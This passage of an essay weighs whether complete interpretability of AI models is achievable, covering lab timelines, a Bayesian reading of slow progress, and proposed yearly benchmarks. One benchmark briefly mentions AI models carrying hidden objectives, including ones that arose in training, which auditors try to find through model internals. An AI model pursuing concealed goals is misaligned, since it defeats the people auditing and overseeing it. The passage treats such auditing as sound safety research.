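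The dispute is partly about time. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that interpretability might succeed before AI reaches "an overwhelming level of power", and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Someone who expects AI that powerful within three years has good reason to prefer methods that already work, even if complete understanding is possible and would be better. DeepMind's change of direction is therefore evidence about what its researchers thought they could achieve soon, and they don't present it as showing that the ambitious aim is impossible.

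### What slow progress can show

How much ten years without success should change our minds depends on how soon we expected success. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that complete understanding is impossible and that it will arrive within 50 years, with each year equally likely. In the second case, the chance of no success in the first ten years is 80 per cent, so ten years without success raise the probability that it is impossible only from 50 to about 56 per cent. If the second possibility were instead success within 12 years, the same ten years would raise that probability to about 86 per cent.

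The record is therefore much stronger evidence against optimistic schedules than against the possibility of understanding. Hendrycks and Hiscott mostly use it to argue about where money should go, which doesn't require showing that success is impossible. The calculation also leaves out the record's partial successes and assumes that people put in the same effort every year. That assumption fails if the work shifts from a few hundred researchers working by hand to thousands of agents running experiments all night.

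If the main obstacle was labour, progress should now become much faster. If it doesn't, pessimists will have better evidence than they had in 2025, because they will be able to rule out a lack of labour as the explanation.

For that evidence to be useful, researchers would have to keep the standard fixed, which they could do by repeating the same few measurements each year on the newest models they can study. One is the size of the largest network whose behaviour they can estimate from its weights as accurately as by running it. Another is the share of randomly chosen prompts for which an attribution graph correctly predicts the effects of new interventions. A third is how many more hidden objectives, including those that arose by accident in training, auditors find with access to a model's internals than without it. If the results stayed flat for several years despite a large increase in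 automated work, that would be a serious empirical argument that people will not understand such models with methods like today's, though a new kind of method could still succeed.
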